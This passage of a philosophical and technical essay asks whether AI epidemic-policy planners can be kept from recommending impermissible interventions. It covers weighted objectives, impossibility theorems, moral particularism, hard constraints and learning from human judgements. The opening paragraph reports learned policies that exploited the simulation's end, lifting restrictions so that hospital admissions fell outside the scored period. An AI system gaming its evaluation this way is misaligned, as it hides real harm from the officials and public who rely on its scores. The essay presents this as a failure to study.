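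Some of the policies also exploited the end of the simulation. They lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, so infections were growing exponentially by late August, but most of the resulting hospital admissions would have come after the simulation stopped. These policies scored well on both objectives. Reymond and colleagues conclude that a policy can match the user's stated preferences and still behave in undesirable ways, so an option with an optimal score can be impermissible.

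Later planners differ mainly in where the weights come from. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) used the same kind of network with three objectives: few infections, few deaths and low economic cost. Their planner kept moderate measures in place when set to balance disease and economic disruption. When set to suppress infections, it imposed strict measures early and then relaxed them. It did nothing when set to protect the economy, and infections and deaths rose several times higher. Chen and Zilka offer the planner as a "what-if" tool and say its economic costs are not calibrated to real ones.

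The cost formula includes closures and quarantine but not vaccination. Under this formula, vaccinating at full strength without restricting anyone would have cost the economy nothing and prevented some infections. The "do nothing" policy therefore does not belong on the front, so the learned front appears to be only approximate.

The planner in *H2-MARL* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) restricts travel between the districts of a city, balancing strain on hospitals against lost mobility. To avoid choosing weights by hand, Luo and colleagues calculate them from the data, giving more weight to whichever harm is spread less evenly over time. They call these weights objective, and the calculation does follow a fixed formula, but how unevenly a harm is spread is a poor measure of how bad it is. Under this method, a restriction that burdened people equally every day would tend to get less weight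 than one that came and went.

The planner that Su, Shelim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Graph World Models for Constrained Epidemic Policy Planning* is guaranteed to stay within the available supplies. It divides vaccines, hospital capacity and money among regions, then replaces each proposed division with the nearest one that fits those supplies. Every division it carried out in tests stayed within budget. People still have to make the moral judgment of how to weigh illness against restriction. Su and colleagues set this tradeoff as a separate number, using 3, 10 or 30 in different tests, and they say that costs and priorities must reflect local economic, ethical and public health considerations.

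Modellers can include fairness among the objectives, as in work on epidemic resource allocation cited by the survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026). Somebody then has to choose a measure of fairness and decide how much health to give up for it. Modellers still face tradeoffs if they leave values out of the comparison. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) used confirmed infections and deaths to compare policies from language-model agents with those that five American states adopted. A policy can do well on both measures by restricting people far too much, so the comparison alone cannot identify a good tradeoff.

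### Impossibility theorems

Officials could perhaps vote on the weights, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet five reasonable conditions at once. The conditions are that the method accepts any set of rankings, follows unanimous preferences, compares two options only by how people rank those two, gives nobody the power of a dictator, and produces a consistent ranking.

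Majority voting can fail the last condition. Suppose a third of the council ranks testing alone first, testing and isolation second, and the stay-at-home order last. Another third prefers testing and isolation, then the order, then testing alone. The last third thinks half-measures are pointless, so it prefers the order, then testing alone, then testing and isolation. Two-thirds of the council then prefer testing alone to testing and isolation, two-thirds prefer testing and isolation to the order, and two-thirds prefer the order to testing alone. Every option loses to another, so the planner has no winner to recommend.

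In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare different people's preferences. Richer information does help the city. If each council member states a value of $w$ instead of a ranking, the cycle disappears, because no value of $w$ puts testing and isolation last of the three options. The planner can then use the median value, and a majority will prefer the resulting option to any other. This works only if the members agree on which harms to count, and members who think half-measures are pointless have no value of $w$ to state.

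Eckersley is more worried by theorems in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of them. The simplest starts with a population in which everyone is very happy. Adding many people whose lives are barely worth living, while making the original people slightly happier, seems no worse. If the added group is large enough, levelling everyone's welfare to just above that of the added people also seems no worse, because it removes a great inequality. Making everyone slightly happier after that is better. The result is a huge population of lives barely worth living, and it must be better than the original one. But it also seems that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If the original population was that one, the ranking is circular, so at least one of these judgements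 must be given up.

The theorem has little bearing on a two-week quarantine, which hardly affects who will exist. It matters more for a planner that advises on fertility treatment or on how many people a region should support in a century. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise among almost any competing goods, such as wellbeing, freedom and fairness, and notes that researchers have already proved some for fairness. The theorem also concerns a complete ranking of all possible populations, whereas a planner only needs to avoid impermissible options among those it can recommend. Eckersley would reply that even small decisions can violate principles that people want respected, and that a series of them can have serious consequences.

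The proposed remedy is to let the planner be uncertain. It might use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then stay open, because if only one is open, the others together imply an answer to it. Alternatively, the planner might assign a probability to each judgement about which option is better. In a circle of $n$ judgements, at least one must then have a probability of $1/n$ or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four judgements above.

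Eckersley suggests that an uncertain planner recommend the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Officials would have to choose this margin too.

### Options that are on a par

There may be no correct $w$ to be uncertain about. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) presents an argument based on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone might be choosing between a career as an accountant, which offers financial security, and one as a musician, which offers artistic pleasure. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, paying the accountant another $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Chang calls options "on a par" when, as here, neither is better and they aren't equal. In her view, a person can choose rationally between them only by committing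 to one of the values.

The same test applies to the city. An official who cannot decide between testing alone and testing with isolation would probably still be undecided if testing alone averted 401 cases instead of 400. But the official may just not know which option is better. Somebody who can't tell which of two large jars holds more beans will not change their mind when one more bean goes into the first, even though one jar does hold more. The argument therefore works only if there is a further reason to think the official's indecision is not just ignorance.

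A planner can use a partial ranking whether officials don't know the right value of $w$ or there is no right value. Suppose they agree only that $w$ is between 150 and 5,000. At every value in that range, testing and isolation beats the stay-at-home order, the district quarantine and home isolation, and testing alone beats doing nothing. Testing alone is best when $w$ is below 171, and testing and isolation is best when it is above 171, so the planner leaves those two unranked and presents both.

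Kozlovski concludes that delegating hard choices to an AI system would damage our agency, because we would no longer decide what kind of people or society to be. This counts against a planner that silently picks one of the two options, but much less against one that shows both and indicates that it ranks neither above the other. If two options are on a par, neither is worse, so recommending either one doesn't breach a duty to avoid worse options.

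### Whose attitude to risk

The best tradeoff can also depend on whom the planner acts for. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. An AI system of the standard design maximises the expected result, so it would send the team to the second accident, where the team would save 1.5 people on average. It would do so even if the chance of saving three were only 34%. Many people would send the team to the first accident, and Thoma argues that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

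The choice looks different to someone designing the system for many rescue centres. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that a designer who controls enough cases must set the system to ignore risk and maximise the average, and that a substantially more cautious setting seems impermissible. A single user, however, is permitted to be cautious. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the system represents.

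$\mathrm{Perm}(s)$ may therefore depend on more than the situation $s$. The same cautious recommendation could be permissible from a planner that represents one city but impermissible from one that a national ministry installs in hundreds of cities. Officials have to settle whom a planner represents before they can say which recommendations would be wrong for it to make.

Thoma's calculation requires the cases to be independent. Road accidents roughly are, but epidemics often aren't. If a measure works only when people with the virus show symptoms before they infect others, it will work in all 100 cities or in none. Repeating the gamble then gives a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, which is no safer than taking it once. The case for ignoring risk is therefore weaker for a ministry's epidemic planner than for a network of rescue centres.

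### Falling short of the best

A planner that misses the best option has not necessarily recommended anything impermissible. The guarantee requires only that $R(s)$ be in $\mathrm{Perm}(s)$, which may contain several options. Suppose the right value of $w$ is 180. Testing and isolation is then the best option, and testing alone falls short by the equivalent of 3,000 restricted person-days. In a city of 100,000, that is about 43 minutes of restriction per resident, so recommending testing alone seems unlikely to wrong anyone. In the tests by Su and colleagues, their planner scored between 1.1% and 4.9% worse than a simple policy that kept restrictions at the highest level the budget allowed, which is a weakness in the planner but hardly a moral offence.

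If the right value of $w$ is 1,000, however, testing alone falls short by 290,000 person-days, mainly because 350 more people become severely ill. Officials who want to exclude recommendations with large shortfalls need to decide how large a shortfall is acceptable.

Under the utilitarian definition of permissibility, only the best available outcome is permissible, so every failure to find it is a violation. Other views require the best only in certain circumstances. When a better option imposes no extra burden on anyone, there is usually no excuse for recommending a worse one. Officials who spend public money and restrict other people's lives arguably have less freedom to choose a second-best option than someone deciding about their own life. In Thoma's rescue example, a setting that seems reasonable in one case leads to the loss of about 50 lives over 100 cases.

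If only the best option is permissible, a small error in the planner's estimates can break the guarantee. Suppose $w$ is 174. If testing alone averts 400 cases, testing and isolation is the only permissible option. If testing alone averts 410 and the other figures stay the same, the boundary moves from 171 to 176, and testing alone becomes the only permissible option. The planner would have to estimate the effect of testing to within ten cases, but the city's range is 250 to 550.

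## Whether moral judgement can be stated as rules

Each of the three duties left officials to judge some matters themselves, such as how close counts as equally effective, how much restriction an averted case justifies, and which harms to count at all. Perhaps rules could settle those matters too. Codifiability is the claim that a finite set of rules could capture all correct moral judgement, and that a person or a machine could apply them without any further judgement. If this is true, keeping a planner from making impermissible recommendations would mostly be a matter of finding the rules.

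### Practical wisdom and reasons that change sides

Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part" and that no theory can deal fully with every particular case. He thought good judgement depends on practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. For example, a doctor may know that patients should hear the truth but still have to judge how much of it a frightened patient can take in at that moment.

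John McDowell revived this idea in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*. He argued that however subtly someone wrote down a moral outlook as rules, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) places both philosophers in the tradition of particularism, which opposes the central role that generalists give principles in morality.

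Jonathan Dancy has defended an especially radical particularism. His main argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is based on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping the sweat from someone's brow is considerate, but this is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow while he works. Similarly, in public health, the number of people a notice reaches usually counts in its favour, but it counts against a notice that lists the names of everyone infected.

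Changing sides is different from being outweighed. In a weighted sum, like those in the epidemic planners, other features can outweigh a feature, but its own contribution always has the same sign. A modeller can allow for reversals by also giving weights to combinations. If each of the features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is either present (1) or absent (0), the formula is

$$v = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \dots$$

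and it continues up to the combination of all $n$ features. With the right weights, it can reproduce any pattern of verdicts at all. But it has $2^n$ weights, which is more than a billion for 30 features. Holism is therefore compatible with a usable rule if most combinations make no difference of their own. If most of them do, nobody could write the rule down.

### Unsettled words

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart identified a different limit, which comes from the wording of rules. His example, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of rules. However carefully lawmakers choose their words, cases will arise that they did not think about, and somebody then has to decide what the rule should mean.

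Hart thought that rules also have a core of settled cases. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller questioned this with the example of a Second World War truck that local people want to mount in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule against vehicles presumably had no wish to keep it out, so even a clear case can depend on what the rule is for.

The city's planner relies on the word "voluntary" in the same way. It records voluntary testing as zero days of restriction. If some employers started to dismiss workers who refuse a test, officials could reasonably disagree about whether testing was still voluntary. But if the programmer defined "voluntary" as "no legal penalty for refusing", the planner would go on recording zero despite the disagreement. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) lists this kind of variation in meaning among three difficulties that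 an autonomous weapon would have to overcome to follow the laws of war.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more general problem about following rules. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that this continues the same pattern. The teacher can offer another rule to explain the first, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too. At some point people must share a way of applying rules, which they acquire through training and practice.

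McDowell used this point to answer the objection that rationality requires consistency, and that it is hard to see how people could act consistently without following some general rule (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025, *Can Machines Act Ethically?*). He replied that Wittgenstein had shown this view of rationality to be a prejudice. If he is right, a wise person can judge consistently without having any set of rules that a programmer could copy.

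But Wittgenstein's problem applies to every use of concepts, including arithmetic, and engineers still build calculators that add correctly. So it doesn't by itself show that a machine can't follow moral rules. Anyone can check a calculator because everyone agrees that 1,000 plus 2 is 1,002, whereas competent officials may disagree about whether a test is voluntary.

### The argument against autonomous weapons

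Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue against weapons that would choose their own targets on the ground that moral judgement cannot be codified as rules. The first three steps below follow the blog Philosophical Disquisitions' reconstruction of their first objection. The last two complete the argument using their assumption, from the ethics of war, that those who fight must be capable of moral judgement.

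1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgement.
5. So armies should not leave decisions to kill to machines.

Purves and colleagues mainly defend the second step, citing McDowell, Dancy and others. Some of the others accept moral principles but think that people need judgement to apply them. Purves and colleagues say less about the first step, which rests on the idea that programmers must give a machine step-by-step instructions.

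The first step is the weaker one. As the blog points out, programmers can give a machine instructions for learning from examples without telling it which acts are right. They might one day copy how a human brain works, also without stating a moral principle. Semler (2025) similarly replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that the codifiability problem concerns how people program machines, and that an artificial agent need not follow a moral rulebook.

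*Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (Groff and Symons, 2023) argues that practical wisdom is based neither on rules nor on generalisations, so a machine that generalises from examples would lack it, just as one that follows rules would. Even if this account of practical wisdom is right, a machine without it could still reach the same verdicts as a person who has it. How often learned systems do so is an empirical question.

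The argument is also about moral judgement, which the guarantee does not require of the planner. The guarantee covers only which interventions the planner recommends. The blog imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong one 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions. Their second objection is that a machine would still not act for the right reasons, which they think the ethics of war requires. Semler disputes this, arguing that even a machine without consciousness could help a stranger because it believes that helping is right. Either way, the objection matters less for a planner, because the officials who adopt its recommendation can have the right reasons for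 doing so.

### Duties that hold other things being equal

W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that morality consists of several basic duties, such as keeping promises, being just, showing gratitude and not causing harm. Each duty always counts, but another can override it. For example, the duty to help a stranger who needs an ambulance overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Childress and colleagues' nine considerations have much the same structure, since none of them is absolute and they are not ranked.

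Ross's theory lists a few duties but gives no rule for what to do when they conflict. The machine ethics researchers Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson tried to have a program learn that rule. Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* describes a case in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons score each option on avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order. Notifying scores (0, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (0, −1, 2). They take the verdict of medical ethics experts, here that the system should not notify, and repeat this for other versions of the case.

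The program derived an explicit rule from these verdicts, which is that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and would either cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. So where three duties matter and the experts agree, it seems possible to state their judgement in one sentence, although somebody still has to judge whether a decision is "fully autonomous".

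Hooker and Kim doubt that the scores would work in other settings. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager imprisoned to satisfy the media and raise its share price, which benefits 10,000 people. If each benefit counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy must count as −10,001 or lower to block the plan. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. They see no reason the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people profit from violating it. A hard constraint against framing innocent people would avoid this problem, but someone would have to realise the planner needed it.

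*Principled Ethics* (Ridge and McKeever 2006) defends "generalism as a regulative ideal", arguing in part that holism does not rule out codification. Suppose that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the pleasure is malicious. Pleasure then counts in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, but one short sentence states when it does. Dancy has replied that if holism is true, any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". That may trouble a philosopher who wants to know why acts are right, but a planner could rely on an accidental principle just as well if somebody knew it held without exception.

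Ridge and McKeever also argue that practical wisdom depends on principles. They think no one could reliably judge new cases unless a finite number of considerations mattered and a finite number of conditions changed how they mattered. Critics answer that practical wisdom may be more limited and may fail in entirely new circumstances. If the critics are right, even a wise official could not guarantee good judgement in every situation.

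The philosopher Selim Berker raises another objection to particularism. He argues that if no finite formula turns all the reasons in a case into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for a reason to "count in favour" of anything. Particularists could accept such a formula, but they would then also have to accept many exceptionless principles.

### A pattern, a statement and a check

The argument that moral judgement can be codified is easier to assess if we separate three claims: that moral verdicts follow a pattern in the facts, that somebody could state this pattern in finitely many words, and that a planner could check a case against the stated pattern in advance.

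Philosophers on both sides accept a version of the first claim, called supervenience, which holds that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If one quarantine is permissible and another is not, they must differ in the disease, the people, the alternatives or something else. A complete description of the facts therefore fixes the verdict. In the notation used earlier, $\mathrm{Perm}(s)$ is a function of $s$.

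This function depends on all the facts, but a planner has only those in its world model. Suppose the city can choose 15,000 people to confine for three days either by lottery or by picking the poor district. If the planner records only the number of people and days, it describes both options identically, although one may be permissible and the other not. A rule that uses this description cannot distinguish them, so a sound rule has to block both.

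The second claim does not follow from the first. If the possible situations are unlimited, there are more possible patterns than finite statements, because one could put all finite statements in a numbered list but not all patterns. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith point out that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argue that this ability would be a mystery if right acts had nothing in common that could be described in other terms. This gives some reason to expect a pattern that people can pick up, but it doesn't show that anybody can write the pattern down, since people also recognise faces they can't describe.

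If a planner's model has finitely many features, a finite statement of the moral verdicts always exists in principle. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion possible cases, and a table could list the verdict for each. Philosophers refuse to call such a table a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant details and would explain nothing. A planner could use the table without explanations, but only after someone had judged each of the trillion cases correctly. A complete description of a wise person's brain would also be, in a sense, a finite statement of how she judges, but it would include her mistakes.

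Even a short, true principle may be impossible to check in advance. An investor succeeds by buying low and selling high, but this is useless as advice because nobody knows which prices are low until later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to distinguish standards, which explain why an act is right, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Maximise happiness" might be a correct standard but a poor guide for choosing between two quarantines. A rule against any contact-tracing app that would ever leak private data is also short, but because of the halting problem, no program can apply it correctly to every app.

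People can sometimes predict behaviour without a statement of the rules behind it. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two imaginary well-behaved people, Gerry and Patty. Gerry is predictable because he accepts moral principles, and Patty because she reliably assesses the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can rely on people like Patty "by and large" to do what is right. That is usually good enough in a neighbour, but a guarantee also has to cover the exceptions.

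### A safe region

The guarantee requires less than codifiability. The rules have to be sound, but they may also block many permissible options. A coastline can be too jagged for any short description, but it is still easy to draw a circle that lies entirely inland. In the same way, simple rules might mark out a set $Q$ of options that are always permissible:

$$(x, s) \in Q \;\Rightarrow\; x \in \mathrm{Perm}(s)$$

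$Q$ could have a short definition even if the complete boundary between right and wrong cannot be codified. The arguments of McDowell and of Purves and colleagues are compatible with this. To be useful, $Q$ must also contain at least one available option in every situation.

Suppose the city tells its planner to recommend only measures that people can refuse without a penalty. Voluntary testing satisfies this rule. But if the clinics give the results to the police, who deport infected people without residence permits, then high turnout, which counted in favour of testing, now counts against it. The city can require that results stay confidential. Someone then points out that the region's only test kits belong to a hospital that needs them for surgery, and the city adds another condition.

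Dancy describes the same process for promises. A generalist says that having promised to do something is always a reason to do it. When critics object, the generalist adds that the promised act must not be immoral, that the promise must not have been extracted by force, and so on. Critics may eventually run out of counterexamples, but Dancy objects that the result is no longer a reason to keep the promise, only an elaborate guarantee that it contains one.

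Even an elaborate guarantee would be a success for the city, because the planner doesn't have to understand why testing is permissible as long as the conditions ensure that it is. But failing to find any more counterexamples doesn't prove that there are none. The list of conditions might be complete, or the people who wrote it might have failed to imagine a case that will occur next winter.

Whether holism removes the safe region depends on how strong the holism is. *Ethics without reasons?* (Crisp, 2007) distinguishes a weak version, which allows some reasons to count the same way in every case, from a strong version, which allows none to. *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) discusses a weak particularism on which only some considerations vary. Under the weak version, a safe region could be built from the considerations that don't vary. Even the strong version doesn't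 prove that the region is empty, because each feature could count for an action in some cases and against it in others while every action with a particular combination of features remained permissible.

Holism does undermine a common way of finding the region. Even if a measure was acceptable in the last ten outbreaks, officials cannot infer that it will be acceptable in the next one unless they know that nothing in the new case reverses or cancels the reasons that made it acceptable. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, roughly "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides them given the facts. "If a measure is voluntary, confidential and cheap, and that's it, it is permissible" may well be true. But the planner can't check whether the clause holds, because it also covers facts that are missing from the planner's world model.

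A second obstacle, independent of holism, is that whether an option is permissible often depends on the alternatives. In the town with the contaminated water, it would be wrong to recommend free masks for anyone who wants one without also recommending a warning about the water, even though the mask offer seems harmless in itself. No description of the mask offer alone would reveal this. A sound definition of $Q$ must therefore refer to the other options, at least by requiring that none of them would prevent far more harm with little added burden. The definition then depends on the action set and on estimates of harm, as the necessity test did.

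So even if morality cannot be stated as rules, it could contain a safe region, but officials would have trouble proving they had found one. Their evidence would be strongest where the measures are mild and familiar, the model covers most of what matters, and there is no neglected emergency that would make a mild response wrong.

### Absolute prohibitions

Some acts may be wrong in every possible case. Ravi Thakral, who compares moral principles to general statements such as "tigers have stripes", allows that some principles have no exceptions, such as the principle that torturing babies just for fun is wrong. If such prohibitions exist, a planner can enforce them as hard constraints in every context.

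True prohibitions do not by themselves guarantee that a planner never recommends an impermissible intervention. A list of them never blocks a permissible option, so it is complete, but it is sound only if it covers every way in which an intervention can be wrong. A planner that obeys ten true prohibitions avoids those ten kinds of wrong but may commit an eleventh. By contrast, everything inside a safe region is permissible, but the region may leave out much that is also permissible.

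Hooker and Kim derive rules from the idea that if certain reasons justify an act for one person, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply. Someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it must accept that others with the same reasons may do so too. But if they all did, the shop would lock up the watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Hooker and Kim present such tests as necessary conditions for acting ethically, which means that a plan that fails one is wrong, but passing doesn't rule out its being wrong for some other reason.

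The most certain prohibitions are the least useful. No health planner is likely to recommend torturing babies just for fun, and the words "just for fun" exclude every case where someone might claim a good purpose. Broader prohibitions would affect what planners recommend, but they are easier to dispute. "Never confine a healthy person" would block the city-wide stay-at-home order and the quarantine of the poor district, and would also prevent a city from briefly holding someone just exposed to a deadly virus. Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that most people accept that everyday principles need some refining. The principle against hurting people, for example, needs an exception for self-defence. Each exception makes the prohibition more plausible and gives the planner another condition to check.

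An invariant reason is also weaker than a prohibition. Crisp suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against an act. Even if it does, a vet may give a dog a painful injection, because other reasons outweigh the pain. A planner can always count such a reason against an intervention, but it cannot treat the reason as a hard constraint.

Within these limits, prohibitions can rule out a measure no matter how many cases it would avert, which no weighting can do. If the city makes it a hard constraint not to frame innocent people or confine a district because its residents are poor, the planner cannot recommend those measures in any situation that its world model describes correctly. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, reports that some defenders of principles see judgement as the skill of finding acts that satisfy the constraints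 set by several principles, and a planner with hard constraints does a mechanical version of this search.

### When every option the rules allow is wrong

Suppose a ship arrives in the city with 300 passengers, some of whom may have a disease that kills a third of those it infects. There is no test or treatment. A hard constraint forbids the planner from confining anyone not known to be infected, so it can recommend only handing out leaflets or doing nothing. Keeping the passengers on board for ten days would almost certainly protect the city's 100,000 residents. The planner obeys its rules and recommends leaflets, but most people would say that this recommendation is seriously wrong.

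This problem has three possible explanations. The prohibition may be false because confining the passengers is permissible here. The planner may have missed an option, such as paying the passengers generously to stay on board. Or the prohibition may be true, and letting the disease into the city may also be wrong. In that case, if the passengers refuse to stay, every option is impermissible, so $\mathrm{Perm}(s)$ is empty and no rule or person could satisfy the guarantee.

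Philosophers disagree about whether the third possibility is real. For a utilitarian, the best available option is always permissible, however terrible it is. On Ross's view, the duties to the passengers and to the city conflict, but one of them matters more overall, so the city can still act rightly. Absolute principles don't allow this solution. Dancy argues that if one principle makes every act of a certain type wrong and another makes every act of a second type right, then one of the principles must be false if any act is of both types. If holding the passengers is such an act, the city has to give up one of its principles. Dancy takes this as a reason to doubt that morality consists of absolute principles, because such principles would make real conflicts between reasons impossible.

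A common compromise is to let a prohibition lapse when enough lives are at stake. The planner could then hold the passengers, but officials would have to decide how many lives are enough, which raises all the difficulties of choosing a cap for proportionality.

They could also add a rule against leaving a large, preventable risk of death in place, and apply it to leaflets and to doing nothing as well. Every option in the ship case would then fail, and the planner would pass the decision to officials with a list of the rules each option breaks.

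## Experience and deliberation, and whether learned systems supply them

Officials who receive the ship case already know which rules each option breaks, so another rule is unlikely to help them. They could ask a port doctor who has managed a quarantine. She might ask whether any passengers need dialysis, which nobody had thought to include in the planner's model. They could also talk to the passengers and learn that most would stay away from the city for ten days if they were housed in a hotel instead of a windowless cabin. The officials might then realise that their goal was only to keep passengers apart from residents, which doesn't require keeping them on the ship.

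The doctor supplies experience, here meaning the ability to notice features of a case that no one listed in advance. In deliberation, people give each other reasons before anyone decides. This can bring in the reasons of the people affected, change the goal, and lead to a decision that officials can defend in public, which Childress and colleagues require.

A computer could supply some of this by producing the right answer. If a program identifies a passenger who needs dialysis, she gets her treatment just as she would if the doctor had noticed. A program could also suggest the hotel. But keeping a passenger there may be permissible only if she has agreed to stay, and a program can't supply her agreement by correctly predicting it.

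The obvious candidates for the rest are systems that learn from examples.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Experience seems to make it easy to recognise an exception to a rule. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied how people do this with the rule against cutting in line. They analysed answers from 301 people, after excluding 106 who failed attention checks. Each person read about a line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom and said whether various people could go straight to the front. The 25 scenarios included a customer who had dropped his soup spoon and another who wanted to buy a second soda. Participants also rated how each case would affect the person cutting in and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

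No simple rule fitted the answers. One possible rule would let people cut in unless they want the main service the line is for. It would let the customer fetch a new spoon and make the other customer wait for his soda, but approval varied too much between scenarios for this rule to explain the variation. The verdicts were most closely related to the rating about everyone doing the same.

The share of people who approved also varied by degrees, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that people were not applying a simple rule. But each participant could only answer yes or no, so the same pattern would appear if everyone followed a strict rule that differed from person to person.

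They used these data to build a model that predicts how acceptable people will find an exception. They describe it as an account of what people think is right, as opposed to what is right. If a planner used the model, someone would still have to decide how much approval is enough for it to break a rule.

Half of the participants rated the consequences before giving their verdicts, and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference in any scenario. Explaining a choice to another person may have more effect than filling in ratings alone.

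### Choosing who gets a kidney

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. The profiles listed each patient's expected gain in years of life, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes.

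Researchers often model such choices with a weighted sum, in which each feature always counts at the same rate. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. A weighted sum that favored a parent of one over a childless patient would favor a parent of three over a parent of one twice as strongly. Some participants counted dependents only if the children or the patient was young, so the weight of one feature varied with another.

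If-then rules can express thresholds, but Keswani and colleagues think that covering every situation might take too many rules to be feasible, and that the rules would have to differ from person to person. A neural network can learn thresholds and interactions that nobody wrote down, so the interviews are evidence against simple models more than against learning in general. Keswani and colleagues still object to networks, because they think a network's verdicts come from a different process than a person's, and that explanations generated afterwards may not make the network trustworthy.

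While giving their reasons, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, which is a harder problem for any model. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six participants were unsure of some of their judgements, and several wanted more information, which they said might change their choice. A model trained on the participants' opening answers would reproduce views that some of them later gave up. Researchers could train it on the final answers instead, but someone would first have to hold the discussions. Twenty interviews are enough to show that a short conversation can produce such changes, but not how common they are.

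### Combining the judgements of many people

A planner for a public body has to learn from people who disagree. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households receive humanitarian aid first. The model is designed to learn from people's choices in 27 core dilemmas, and it explains those choices by the weights people give to seven ethical criteria. It has eight sets of weights and blends them using background information about each participant.

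There are eight sets because a single average can misrepresent everyone. Suppose half of the participants care only about hunger and the other half only about family size. One household scores 10 on hunger and 0 on size, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 6 on both. With averaged weights, the first two score 5 and the third scores 6, so the third gets the aid, although neither group would have put it first. This may be a fair compromise, but nobody proposed or defended the rule behind it. Nowak also cites a proof that, when people have hidden differences, fitting one set of preferences to them can give the highest rank to an option that harms a minority.

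Eight sets of weights show the disagreement, but an agency still has to decide how to combine them. Nowak also acknowledges that describing the choice by seven criteria is already a moral decision.

Nowak tested the model on an invented population with known values, because real people's moral preferences can't be checked against known answers. The model had to infer the population's values from about 98 million usable choices. It passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had specified beforehand, though two of them are weaker than their titles suggest. This shows that the software can find a pattern of this kind where one exists, but not that real people's judgements have such a pattern or are right. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data. Before its launch, the study had answers from only 12 people, and Nowak set them all aside as internal testing.

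Even correct moral weights help little if the planner has the wrong facts about each household. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of people and missed 53% of those it was meant to reach. These were errors about who was poor, so moral learning would not have corrected them.

AllotNet puts households in a queue for a person to review and never rejects anyone by itself. But if the money runs out before the end of the queue, a low place in it has the same effect as a rejection.

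### How language models reason about dilemmas

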